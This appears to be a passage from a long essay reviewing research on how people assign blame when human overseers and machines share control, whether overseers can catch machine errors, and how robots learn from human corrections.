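Some cars have a human driver and a machine driver, one of which drives while the other monitors and can intervene. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and several colleagues studied crashes of such cars in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). In some of their stories, the main driver is on a safe course, but the monitoring driver wrongly intervenes and steers into a pedestrian, who dies. In others, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the monitoring driver does nothing to prevent the death, so both have made a mistake.

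When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver. In the first experiment, with 786 Americans, that driver's ratings were 64 points higher than the other's on a 100-point scale. Whether that driver was human or a machine made no reliable difference.

When the human and the machine both made a mistake, people blamed the human more, whether the human or the machine was supposed to be monitoring. The difference was about 17 points in each of the first two experiments.

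This seems to be because people blame a machine less when a human shares control. When machines did both the driving and the monitoring, participants gave them an average rating of 68. A machine that drove with a human monitor got 57, and a machine that monitored a human driver got 53. The machine behaved the same way in each case. In the second experiment, a fully automated car got 76, compared with 60 for a machine with a human monitor.

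The later experiments found much smaller differences. When 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, the human's rating was 11 points higher than the machine's. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was only 2.6 points higher. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it had the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups. It supports the claim that people do not blame the machine more when both drivers have erred, but because it is so small, it is weak evidence that they treat the human much more harshly.

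In their main analysis, Awad and colleagues combined ratings of blame with ratings of causal responsibility, and ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it, so the results don't show how these differ. Participants gave the car and the company similar ratings, which may mean that people who blame a machine are thinking of its maker.

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had 198 people read six stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. The driver was always a human for some participants and always a machine for others. Those who read about a machine blamed the driver more for the same mistakes, in both simple and complex traffic situations. A machine may therefore get more blame than a human when each drives alone, but less when they drive together and both make mistakes.

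Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied humans and machines that act independently, with neither supervising the other. Their three experiments with 628 people used stories about driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm more than whoever had followed it, and did so equally for humans and machines. This agrees with what Awad and colleagues found when only one driver made a mistake. It also suggests that people have no general preference for blaming one kind of agent, at least when they know who did something wrong.

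Whom people blame for the pallet accident depends largely on whether they think the overseer made a mistake. She was looking at another robot, which was part of her job. People who consider this a mistake will think both the machine and the human erred, and may excuse the robot partly because she was there. Others will probably blame the robot or the companies. An employer could influence this judgment by describing her in the accident report as "inattentive" or as "monitoring robot 4".

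### A manual mode nobody used

People may blame the overseer for not pressing her stop button even if she had no chance to. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) report several experiments on manual modes, which let a person take over from a machine. Participants assigned more responsibility to a person who could in theory have taken control, even when this person lacked the time or ability to do so.

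Arnestad and colleagues examined two possible reasons why a manual mode might lead people to blame the person overseeing a machine. It may make them see her as a cause of the accident, and it may help them imagine her preventing it. Both reactions are understandable when there is a stop button, but Porter and colleagues hold that blame requires a practical choice, and she had none if there was no time to press the button.

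A manual mode also reduces how much people blame the manufacturer and the AI, according to the paper, as quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control*. This gives manufacturers a reason unrelated to safety to install a stop button. The button makes the machine safer if the overseer has time to press it, but it could also make her look guilty of injuries she could not have prevented. After an accident, before anyone discusses what she should have done, the company should therefore establish how many seconds she had, what her screen showed and what else she was watching.

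Participants still preferred to have a manual mode, even if the AI was more efficient and the manual mode cost extra. An overseer might similarly ask for a stop button on every robot without realising that each button could add to the blame she would face.

Awad and colleagues worry that drivers might instead learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine gets the blame. If Arnestad and colleagues are right, this would often fail, because people would still blame a driver who could have taken over.

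### When the story includes a developer

Most of these stories say little about whoever built the machine. Carro and Lagnado added a developer in an experiment with another 160 people. In one version, Brown again orders the AI to hack the bank. The developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways of attacking banks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants gave Brown 88 points of blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49.

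In the other version, Brown asks only for quick money, then leaves the AI unsupervised and goes grocery shopping. The developer has not tested the system properly and says that users are supposed to watch it continuously. Participants gave the developer about 82 points, the AI 68 and Brown 36. Brown had received 50 points in the earlier story without a developer, although nobody in that story mentioned that he had failed to supervise the AI.

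Carro and Lagnado added Brown's shopping trip and the careless developer at the same time, so we can't tell how each affected blame. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the research on manual modes, even though Brown could have watched the AI and people blamed him less. Leaving may have increased the blame on Brown, while the developer's carelessness reduced it by more. People may also have thought it unreasonable to expect an ordinary user to supervise software all day. An overseer has less of an excuse than Brown for not watching, because her employer pays her to watch the machine.

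Mentioning other parties can reduce the user's blame even when those parties aren't human. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, the tool got 79 points of blame, the model 70, and Brown, the user, 28. But people did not excuse a user who intended the crime, and Brown got 93 points when he had ordered the hacking.

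Carro and Lagnado conclude that their findings conflict with the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when the AI acted on its own initiative. The findings show that people can usually find somebody to blame, but Matthias's argument concerns whom it is fair to blame, and participants can blame people unfairly. They also placed much of the blame on the AI, which nobody can meaningfully punish, so the retribution gap Danaher describes could remain.

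How much people blame an overseer can depend on who describes the accident. A company's first statement might mention only the robot and the person watching it. If the company added that the manufacturer had tested the robot without people in the bays, readers would probably blame the overseer less.

### Dividing blame and rating it

Researchers also measure blame in different ways. Carro and Lagnado had participants rate each party separately, so someone could give both Brown and the AI 100 points. Nyilasy and colleagues had participants use a single slider, so any responsibility they took from the AI went to the employee.

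Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), found that people blame an AI more if they think of it as having a humanlike mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that such people also tended to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

This makes the loan experiments harder to interpret. A higher share for the employee could mean that people blamed the employee more, or that they blamed an AI less than they would have blamed a human colleague, which raised the employee's share because the slider divided responsibility between the two. The experiments with cars support the second possibility, because participants rated each driver separately, and the clearest change was that they blamed the machine less when a human shared control. If the same is true of loans, "AI-induced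 human responsibility" partly reflects leniency towards the AI.

The method does not explain everything. Participants rated Brown separately, but their ratings of him still fell when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components. Meier and colleagues also found in their last experiment that people who blamed one party more blamed the other less. Many people seem to treat blame as a fixed amount to share out. Baum and colleagues reject this view of responsibility.

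An internal inquiry could avoid part of the problem if its form included a separate question about what each party should have done differently. Investigators could then criticise the manager without having to decide how guilty the overseer was. If they instead have to state what percentage of an accident was the overseer's fault, they must blame her more in order to blame the robot or the manager less.

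### Juries and real workplaces

A jury may have to decide whether a driver, an overseer or a company was at fault. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, the legal scholar Joseph Avery tested how potential jurors might assign blame. He considers the handoff, when a machine passes control to a person, the important moment. One of his experiments involved a crash of a partly autonomous car, and the other involved a court official who relied on a racially biased algorithm for a bail decision.

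When a machine handed control to a person, Avery's participants, who were all eligible to serve on a jury, placed most of the fault on that person, even when her situation was so difficult that she probably could not have met any relevant standard of care. The result was the same whether Avery asked about blame, cause, legal liability or moral failure. When one human handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally. Avery calls the tendency to blame the human after a machine's handoff "fumble bias" and thinks it could give technology companies an advantage in court.

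The result is close to what Awad and colleagues found in their first experiments, and it resembles the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Avery's explanation differs from the one Nyilasy and colleagues prefer. He found that people placed more fault on a party the more they thought it capable of moral judgement. Nyilasy and colleagues' questions about the AI's mind included whether it could tell right from wrong, but the answers did not help explain how people divided responsibility. Moral capacity may have mattered more in Avery's experiments because he compared very different parties, including companies and developers. People may also think about a car crash differently from a bad loan.

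Vignettes leave out most of what happens in a trial. Jurors hear witnesses, listen to lawyers for both sides and discuss the case with each other. The judge tells them which legal questions to answer, and they usually can't answer with a number between 0 and 100. They might decide that the overseer was careless and that the manufacturer sold a defective robot, and the injured worker could win against both. In Avery's last experiment, participants who learned about the problems with handoffs were somewhat less biased against the human. This suggests that instruction can help, although he says it needs more research.

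Many cases also never reach a jury. After the Tempe crash, for example, Uber settled and the driver pleaded guilty. The views of ordinary people can still influence these outcomes, because lawyers negotiating a settlement try to predict what a jury would do. But whom the participants in these experiments blame is a different question from whether a prosecutor can prove a crime.

Awad and colleagues also caution that their participants knew the crashes were invented. After a real crash, people see upsetting details, read opinion pieces and listen to community leaders, all of which can change whom they blame. The researchers note that press attention focused on the human drivers after the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and Uber's test car in 2018. This is consistent with their results, but two cases are too few to show how well vignettes predict public opinion, and people had good reason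 to blame the Uber driver.

In a workplace, the people who assign blame usually have something to lose. A manager who blames the robot may have to explain why he bought it, and an overseer who accepts responsibility may lose her job. Participants in an online experiment risk nothing by moving a slider, so those who took responsibility for an imaginary loan might have behaved very differently at a real bank. Kim and Hinds did have people work with a robot, and those people blamed themselves less when it was more autonomous.

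Familiarity could also change the results. Awad and colleagues collected their first data in 2017, when few people had ridden in a driverless car. Someone who has worked beside robots for years may know how often they misjudge a bay, and may not expect a colleague monitoring six of them on a screen to catch every mistake. Most participants came from English-speaking countries, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about what an employee owes her employer.

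Accident and disciplinary records would provide more direct evidence. Researchers could compare similar accidents involving robots with and without a stop button, and count how often the employer disciplined the overseer, retrained the robot or changed the layout. Companies rarely publish such records, but regulators and insurers could ask for them.

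## Whether a person who watches a machine can catch its mistakes

People often blame an overseer for an accident that she could in theory have stopped, so it matters whether she could have stopped it in practice. Researchers have tested drivers, teachers and novices in charge of a simulated drone, and many of those tested failed to stop the machine's mistakes.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only if she meets four conditions.

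| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the warehouse overseer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would make a real difference to the machine or its effects | The stop button is broken, or the pallet lands before she can press it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the danger and choose an action that averts it | Her screen does not show the worker's foot |
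| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her mind on the job | The work is so dull that anyone's attention would wander |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risks, with due regard for other people's interests | Her bonus depends on how many pallets the robots move |

An overseer can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and a more dangerous machine may require more of each. Sterz and colleagues also hold that an overseer with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, whatever her intentions. If she saw the foot but didn't care enough to press the button, she would be responsible but ineffective. She would not be responsible if she had no chance of seeing it, and an employer who blamed her anyway would be using her as a moral crumple zone.

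### Power to intervene

A stop button is useful only if the overseer has time to press it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* explains that a driver who has stopped following the traffic needs time to work out what is happening on the road and what the car is doing. A sudden failure may not leave her that time. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* concluded from a simulator experiment that drivers are generally unsuited to noticing a malfunction by themselves. It recommended that the car warn them before a bend it might not manage, at least 1.74 seconds before they have to steer.

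People can also react in time but react badly. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drove less steadily than those who had been steering all along. Skills also fade over months or years. The junior pilots of Air France Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automatic systems. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that the aviation industry has learned to encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then. A warehouse could have its overseers steer the robots manually for an hour a week.

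Since people are slow and out of practice, an employer might have software narrow down their options in an emergency. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 274 people, who each watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In every video the drone got into a critical situation, such as bad weather, and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked up to five of the actions as unsafe, leaving each participant six, four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine videos, the AI left the correct action available. In the last, every action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted all participants to experience a failure.

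Unsurprisingly, participants with one permitted action made better decisions than everyone else, because they only had to accept the choice of an AI that was always right. More surprisingly, participants with two permitted actions did no better than those with six. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, so it may have removed mainly those that people would have rejected anyway.

Participants' sense of responsibility changed at the same point, between one permitted action and two. Those with one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible participants felt.

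This is a dilemma for anyone who wants an overseer both to improve safety and to be responsible for the outcome. Participants felt responsible when they had a real choice, but narrowing that choice didn't improve their decisions. The decisions did improve when participants had no real choice, but only because the AI was making them. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require an overseer who has no real choice. They also warn that designers may be tempted to offer a useless second option, which would make the overseer feel responsible without giving her more control.

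The experiment can't show how well people correct an AI's mistakes, because the AI made none in the first nine videos and nobody could have corrected its mistake in the last video. If the AI had sometimes blocked the right action, a wider choice might have been safer. The participants were also novices, and no real drone was at risk.

### Seeing a danger without recognising it

The pallet overseer was looking at another robot, so a better screen or a second overseer might have helped. But people can look straight at a danger and not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 people supervise a Volvo that drove itself around a test track in Sweden.

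In tests with 76 drivers, a Volvo followed another vehicle for half an hour at up to 70 kilometres per hour. The vehicle in front then swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Although the drivers had their eyes on the object, 21 of them (28%) hit it.

The researchers had told all 76 drivers that the car might not detect objects in its lane and that they would have to intervene. Sixty of them had also received classroom training. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later examined the same drives and found that about a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12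 of the 46 who did not have to.

Trust made a much bigger difference. Of the 46 drivers who said they strongly trusted the car to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. Almost all the drivers who crashed (95%) said they expected the car to act. They could see the object and could have steered around it, but they wrongly believed they didn't need to. They seem to have given more weight to half an hour of faultless driving than to the instructions.

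However, drivers rated their trust after the event, so some of those who crashed may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves. A rubbish bag on an empty test track is also less alarming than a pedestrian, so more drivers might have reacted on a real road.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. People use the output as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is especially likely when the machine is usually right, because it then makes sense to attend to something else.

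*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment on how 1,339 teachers in Greece responded to a wrong mark. Each teacher saw a student's work, a checklist showing which of its five parts were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The work had either four correct parts and deserved an 8, or one correct part and deserved a 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had suggested the mark and the rest that an algorithm had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

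When the suggested mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the algorithm label widened this gap from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no measurable difference.

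An extra 0.2 or 0.3 points is a small effect on a ten-point scale. The remaining error is more worrying. Even with a checklist that practically gave them the answer, these teachers gave marks that were well over a point off on average, whoever they thought had made the suggestion. Real marking is less clear-cut, and teachers often do it when tired or rushed. These conditions could make them rely more on the algorithm, though they could also make them think harder for themselves.

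On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade students, but this reluctance did not help them catch its mistakes. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The label seemed to have the strongest effect on teachers who were younger, had more education or were confident with technology, but the differences between these groups were uncertain.

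The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh algorithm as more competent. But they also report that teachers considered the algorithm less able than a human colleague, whether its mark was too low or too high. Teachers answered the questions about competence after giving their marks, so their answers may partly reflect how they had just marked.

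### Attention and motivation

The better a machine works, the less its overseer has to do, and the harder it becomes for her to pay attention. Victor and colleagues call this an "irony of automation", because good automation makes people less able to step in when it fails. The other 30 drivers in their study had only brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. (Their car braked by itself.)

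*On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* reports changes in drivers' attention during ten-minute drives in a simulator, but notes that these changes might take longer in a real car.

If nothing goes wrong for some time, people may also stop checking because they have never been punished for skipping checks. Sterz and colleagues call this "learned carelessness", a term from earlier research on automation. They are unsure whether to count it as a loss of self-control or as a change in the overseer's intentions. The distinction matters for blame, because it would be harsher to blame someone for a wandering mind that nobody could have prevented than for deciding that checking was a waste of time.

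Reminders can help with attention. In the Volvo experiments they kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes. Motivation is harder to restore with an alert. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in computer science and psychology checked an AI's marking of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistake they thought the AI was likely to make.

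Boredom becomes a bigger problem when the work lasts for months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides their teaching, the tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and each gave feedback on at least five a week. They disliked the repetition and had little contact with the students or each other over this work. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors couldn't tell whether it had any effect.

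The researchers then changed the tutors' software. A filter let the tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that no screen design can solve this if the overseer's corrections don't visibly change what the machine does. The study had only eight tutors, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that the warehouse should tell its overseer what happened after she reported a near miss.

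### Counting missed errors and false stops

An overseer can also stop a machine that is working correctly. Suppose the pallet robot makes an error in one of every 1,000 actions, and the overseer catches 70% of the errors but also stops 2% of the correct actions. The 70% is close to the share of Volvo drivers who avoided the object.

In 10,000 actions, the robot makes 10 errors. The overseer catches seven and misses three. The other 9,990 actions are correct, but she stops about 200 of them (2%). She therefore stops the robot about 207 times, and only seven of those stops (3.4%) prevent an error.

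The result would be very different for a bad robot. For comparison, the table shows the same overseer's work with a robot that errs in one of every five actions.

| In 10,000 actions | Robot that errs once in 1,000 | Robot that errs once in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 2,000 |
| Errors she catches | 7 | 1,400 |
| Errors she misses | 3 | 600 |
| False stops | About 200 | 160 |
| Share of her stops that prevent an error | About 3% | About 90% |

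With the better robot, she makes about 29 false stops for each error she catches. If a false stop wastes a minute, preventing a broken foot is easily worth 29 minutes, but preventing a torn wrapper probably isn't. The company should therefore compare the harm from the errors with the time lost to false stops before it decides how cautious she should be.

The example also assumes, too optimistically, that she performs equally well with both robots. An overseer who finds that 29 of every 30 stops were unnecessary may start to hesitate, and a manager who sees the lost time may encourage her to. She would then make fewer false stops but miss more errors. If she looks away because errors are so rare, she might miss more of them without making fewer false stops.

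Doctors can also make the mistake of disregarding useful information from a machine. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which extra information about a case improved professional radiologists' performance on average, but an AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two partly overlapped. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

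People can trust a machine too much in one task and too little in another, so this need not conflict with the evidence of automation bias. Telling an overseer to be more sceptical could therefore lead her to miss fewer errors but stop the machine unnecessarily more often. An employer has to count both kinds of mistake to know whether she has improved.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments nevertheless treat a human overseer as a safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposed laws, official guidance and documents about two kinds of risk-assessment tool in the United States. He focused on oversight of individual decisions, such as when a judge decides whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

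Green finds two flaws in these policies. They assume people can oversee algorithms, although most of the research he reviews suggests people can't do so reliably. As a result, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate or biased system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and the company that sold the system can pass the blame to a junior employee.

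The argument also applies to the warehouse. A manager who would never let a poorly tested robot work unsupervised near people might allow it if someone is watching the robot on a screen. If that supervisor catches few of the robot's mistakes, her presence has made the workers less safe, because the manager would otherwise have kept the robot out.

Green wants agencies to justify each high-stakes use of an algorithm in writing before it begins, rather than let algorithms decide alone or avoid them altogether. Agencies would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green also holds that a government shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even if a person checks every result.

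This review would be slow, and an agency might keep using a worse procedure while it collected evidence. Human officials also make biased and inconsistent decisions, so delay harms people too. That is a reason to keep the review quick, but it hardly justifies relying on an untested overseer.

### Oversight that works better

Sterz and colleagues reply to critics such as Green that the evidence is mixed. In some studies people did catch automated systems' errors, and training that exposes them to such errors can help them do so. Design also matters. They describe a method in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software decides by itself; otherwise a person chooses from the set. This restriction made decisions more accurate in certain tasks, so narrowing the options can help even when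 it leaves a real choice, although it did not in the drone experiment.

A timely warning can help too. Pipkorn and colleagues expected drivers to react sooner if the car alerted them to the obstacle. In a later test, a car signaled its drivers to take over shortly before a hazard came into view, and all of them took over without a collision. That car was designed to drive without supervision until it signaled for help, so its drivers had a different task from drivers who must watch a car continuously.

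Gaube and colleagues rank error detection as more demanding than handover, which fits these results. Drivers who had to notice the problem themselves often failed, while those who received a request to take over succeeded. But a machine can request a takeover only if it detects that it needs help. The trained pallet robot classed an occupied bay as clear, and if its confidence in that classification was high, nothing would have triggered an alert.

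People can also improve results by supplying preferences and knowledge of the situation that the machine lacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several recent systems in which software agents did better with a human in the loop than alone. In one study, collaboration improved the results for both real and simulated users, though tasks took more steps with simulated users. People in such systems can contribute what they know as well as correct errors. This is very different from watching for one mistake in 1,000 actions, so these results are weak evidence that an overseer at a screen would catch that mistake.

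An employer can reduce automation bias by having people form their own judgement before they see the machine's output, as Sterz and colleagues suggest. A teacher, for example, could mark a paper before seeing the algorithm's mark. This uses up much of the time the algorithm was supposed to save, so a school might do it only for a sample of papers. The method would not work for the pallet robot, which acts long before anyone could judge every bay.

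The most direct way to find out whether a particular overseer can do her job is to test her. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the machine has a stop button and that someone has warned the overseer about automation bias. The Volvo drivers would have passed a similar check, since they had working brakes and had heard about the car's limits. In a test, the overseer would watch the machine for a set period while the inspector recorded which errors she caught and whether she intervened correctly.

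Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are expensive and that their results may not apply to another workplace or an updated machine. A warehouse could still run a simple version by placing a dummy in a bay at unannounced times, with a technician ready to halt the robot. The test should take place late in a normal shift, with all six robots running, because an overseer who is fresh and expecting a test will probably do better than usual.

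## Who learns from the mistake: the machine, its maker or nobody

After the accident, the overseer will probably watch that bay more closely, but the robot may lower its next pallet onto a foot in the same way. Many people see this as a basic difference between humans and machines, because a person can understand a mistake and do better, while a machine repeats it until somebody repairs the machine.

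The robot with the written rule doesn't learn from its mistakes. Its threshold stays at ten centimetres until a programmer changes it, no matter how many feet the robot hits. The trained robot doesn't learn from its mistakes either if the manufacturer locked its software before delivery, because it stopped learning when its training ended. Similarly, a chatbot can apologise for a wrong answer and then give the next customer the same one, because the apology doesn't change the model. When Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt, it was the airline that noted the problem, and only after he had sent a screenshot.

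Some machines do learn from their mistakes, because developers retrain them on those mistakes. People learn less reliably than we tend to assume. A human overseer can learn from an accident only if somebody tells her what happened, and if she leaves, her replacement may know nothing about it.

### How a robot learns from corrections

A simple way to train a robot is to record a person doing the task and have the robot's model copy her. But a skilled person rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. Once the robot drifts off course, it faces situations that no recording covers and is likely to make another mistake.

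Corrections fill this gap in five steps:

1. The robot attempts the task with its current model.
2. A person watches and takes over when something goes wrong, often by remote control.
3. The system stores what the robot's sensors showed and what the person did about it.
4. The developers add these records to the earlier examples and retrain the model on all of them.
5. The robot tries again with the new model and gets into different trouble, which the person corrects in turn.

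The classic version of this method is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. An expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner got into. Robot developers now often let the person decide when to step in.

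Ross and colleagues also explain mathematically why corrections help. Suppose a task has T steps, and a robot that only copies has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step while in situations like those in the recordings. In the worst case, it gets every step wrong after its first mistake, so a mistake at the first step spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most about ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the task's length. Ross and colleagues use the simpler limit T²ε, from earlier work by two of them.

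With corrections, the robot has practised in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The limit is uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in those situations and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. This limit grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. The table leaves out the constant and assumes that ε is one in 1,000 and that u is two steps when the expert can recover from the mistake.

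| Steps in the task | Spoiled steps per attempt, copying alone (worst case) | Spoiled steps per attempt, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 5 | 0.2 |
| 200 | About 20 | 0.4 |
| 400 | About 80 | 0.8 |

The advantage depends on u being small, which means the expert must be able to recover quickly from the robot's mistakes. If the robot sets a pallet down crookedly, a person can straighten it in a few seconds, and the robot can learn to do the same. When a mistake causes harm that nobody can undo, such as a broken foot, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for copying alone. A warehouse should therefore collect corrections with dummies in place of people in the bays, or have the overseer step in well before the pallet comes near anyone.

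### What robots trained on corrections achieve

Recent robots learn from their own attempts as well as from corrections. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second model learns from these records to estimate how far the robot is from finishing the task. If an action brings the robot closer than expected, the training software labels it as good. The main model then trains on both good and bad actions, with their labels, so that it can learn which actions to avoid instead of copying them.

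On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how much work the robot finished in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These results are impressive, but the robot still failed sometimes, and a failure in folding laundry doesn't hurt anyone.

Later systems need few corrections. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), an AI model uses a person's correction and short comment to propose a reason for the correction, such as that the robot should not tilt a mug while putting it down. With five to eight corrections per task, the robot got 61.0% of the way through real tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next best method. The corrections also carried over to new objects and scenes. This weakens the claim that only people can draw a general lesson from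 a single mistake, though a person still had to notice the mistake.

*Q-OIL* (2026) reports that people's corrections are often not the best action, and that people step in when a robot's progress stalls. The warehouse's pallet robot was moving smoothly when it hit the worker's foot, so an overseer who waits for robots to get stuck would supply few corrections for the most dangerous kind of mistake.

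Developers have found ways to cope with poor corrections, but not with missing ones. *BEE* (2026) describes software that estimates how consistent people's corrections are for each part of a movement. The robot stays close to the human example where people agree and has more freedom where they don't. With this method, it succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods, and needed the fewest interventions. A humanoid robot in *ROVE* (2026) also kept improving over several rounds of imperfect corrections. Needing fewer interventions benefits the employer but makes it harder for the overseer to stay attentive.

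In *ESI* (2026), a larger AI model, rather than a human, supplies the corrections. That would save the overseer a lot of work, but if the larger model also failed to recognise a person bending down, it would not correct the robot.

In several of these systems, the robot learns in rounds. It collects records while it works, and the developers retrain the model afterwards. A manufacturer that works this way can test each new version before any customer's robot runs it. Learning in rounds largely removes Matthias's worry about machines that change while in use, after their makers have finished testing. It also means that somebody approved the version that lowered the pallet.

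### Whether people think a machine can learn

Most people seem to doubt that machines learn as well as humans do. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) told 200 people about either a psychologist or an algorithm that judged personality traits. Both were right 80% of the time. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.8 and the algorithm's at 4.5. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more (5.0 against 4.6).

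Another 400 people read about a similar choice, but some of them saw a record that had improved from 60% to 80% over a year. Seeing this improvement raised trust in the algorithm from 4.5 to 5.0, the same level as for the psychologist. It did not change trust in the psychologist, presumably because people already assumed a human would learn.

Evidence of learning also affected what people chose. In one study, 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm, with a possible bonus for picking the more accurate one. Among those who knew nothing about the algorithm, 27% chose it. The share was 51% among those who knew it was right 80% of the time, and 66% among those who also saw that it had improved. None of the three groups knew anything about the psychologist's record, so part of this difference may reflect a preference for the option people knew more about.

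*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) measured how far people followed a program's advice after watching it make mistakes. The 452 participants estimated how many calls a call centre would receive, saw an adviser's estimate and could then change their own. Their score was the size of this change divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who started at 5,000 calls, saw an estimate of 6,000 and moved to 5,400 would score 40%.

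That is almost exactly the average score for participants who had watched a program make errors over eight practice rounds without improving (39.9%). When the program had improved, the average was 63.6%, even though its average error across the practice rounds was higher (6.3%, compared with 5.5% for the other program). By the last round, the two were about equally accurate. People may have expected the improvement to continue, which would be a sensible reason to prefer the improving program. But that expectation could also lead them to trust a machine too soon.

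A label can have a similar effect without any evidence of improvement. When Reich and colleagues let people judge a piece of art themselves or leave it to a program, 44% chose the program when it was called an "algorithm" and 67% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five further studies with 1,167 people, in which a "learning" label made them more willing to use algorithms for financial and medical tasks.

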